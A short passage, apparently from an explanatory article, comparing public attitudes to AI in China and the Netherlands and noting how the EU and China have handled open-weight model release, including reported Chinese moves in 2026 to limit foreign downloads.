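Public opinion is harder to trace in either place. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 36 per cent in the Netherlands. The Chinese respondents were all online and tended to be richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and the question did not mention open weights. Despite this difference in attitudes, both the EU and China have made allowances for open release, and in both places companies took part directly in the discussions.

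Chinese state media have cited public opinion mainly to argue against foreign restrictions, as CGTN did with its online poll in July 2026. That month, the Commerce Ministry was reportedly asking Chinese companies about stopping foreigners from downloading their best models.
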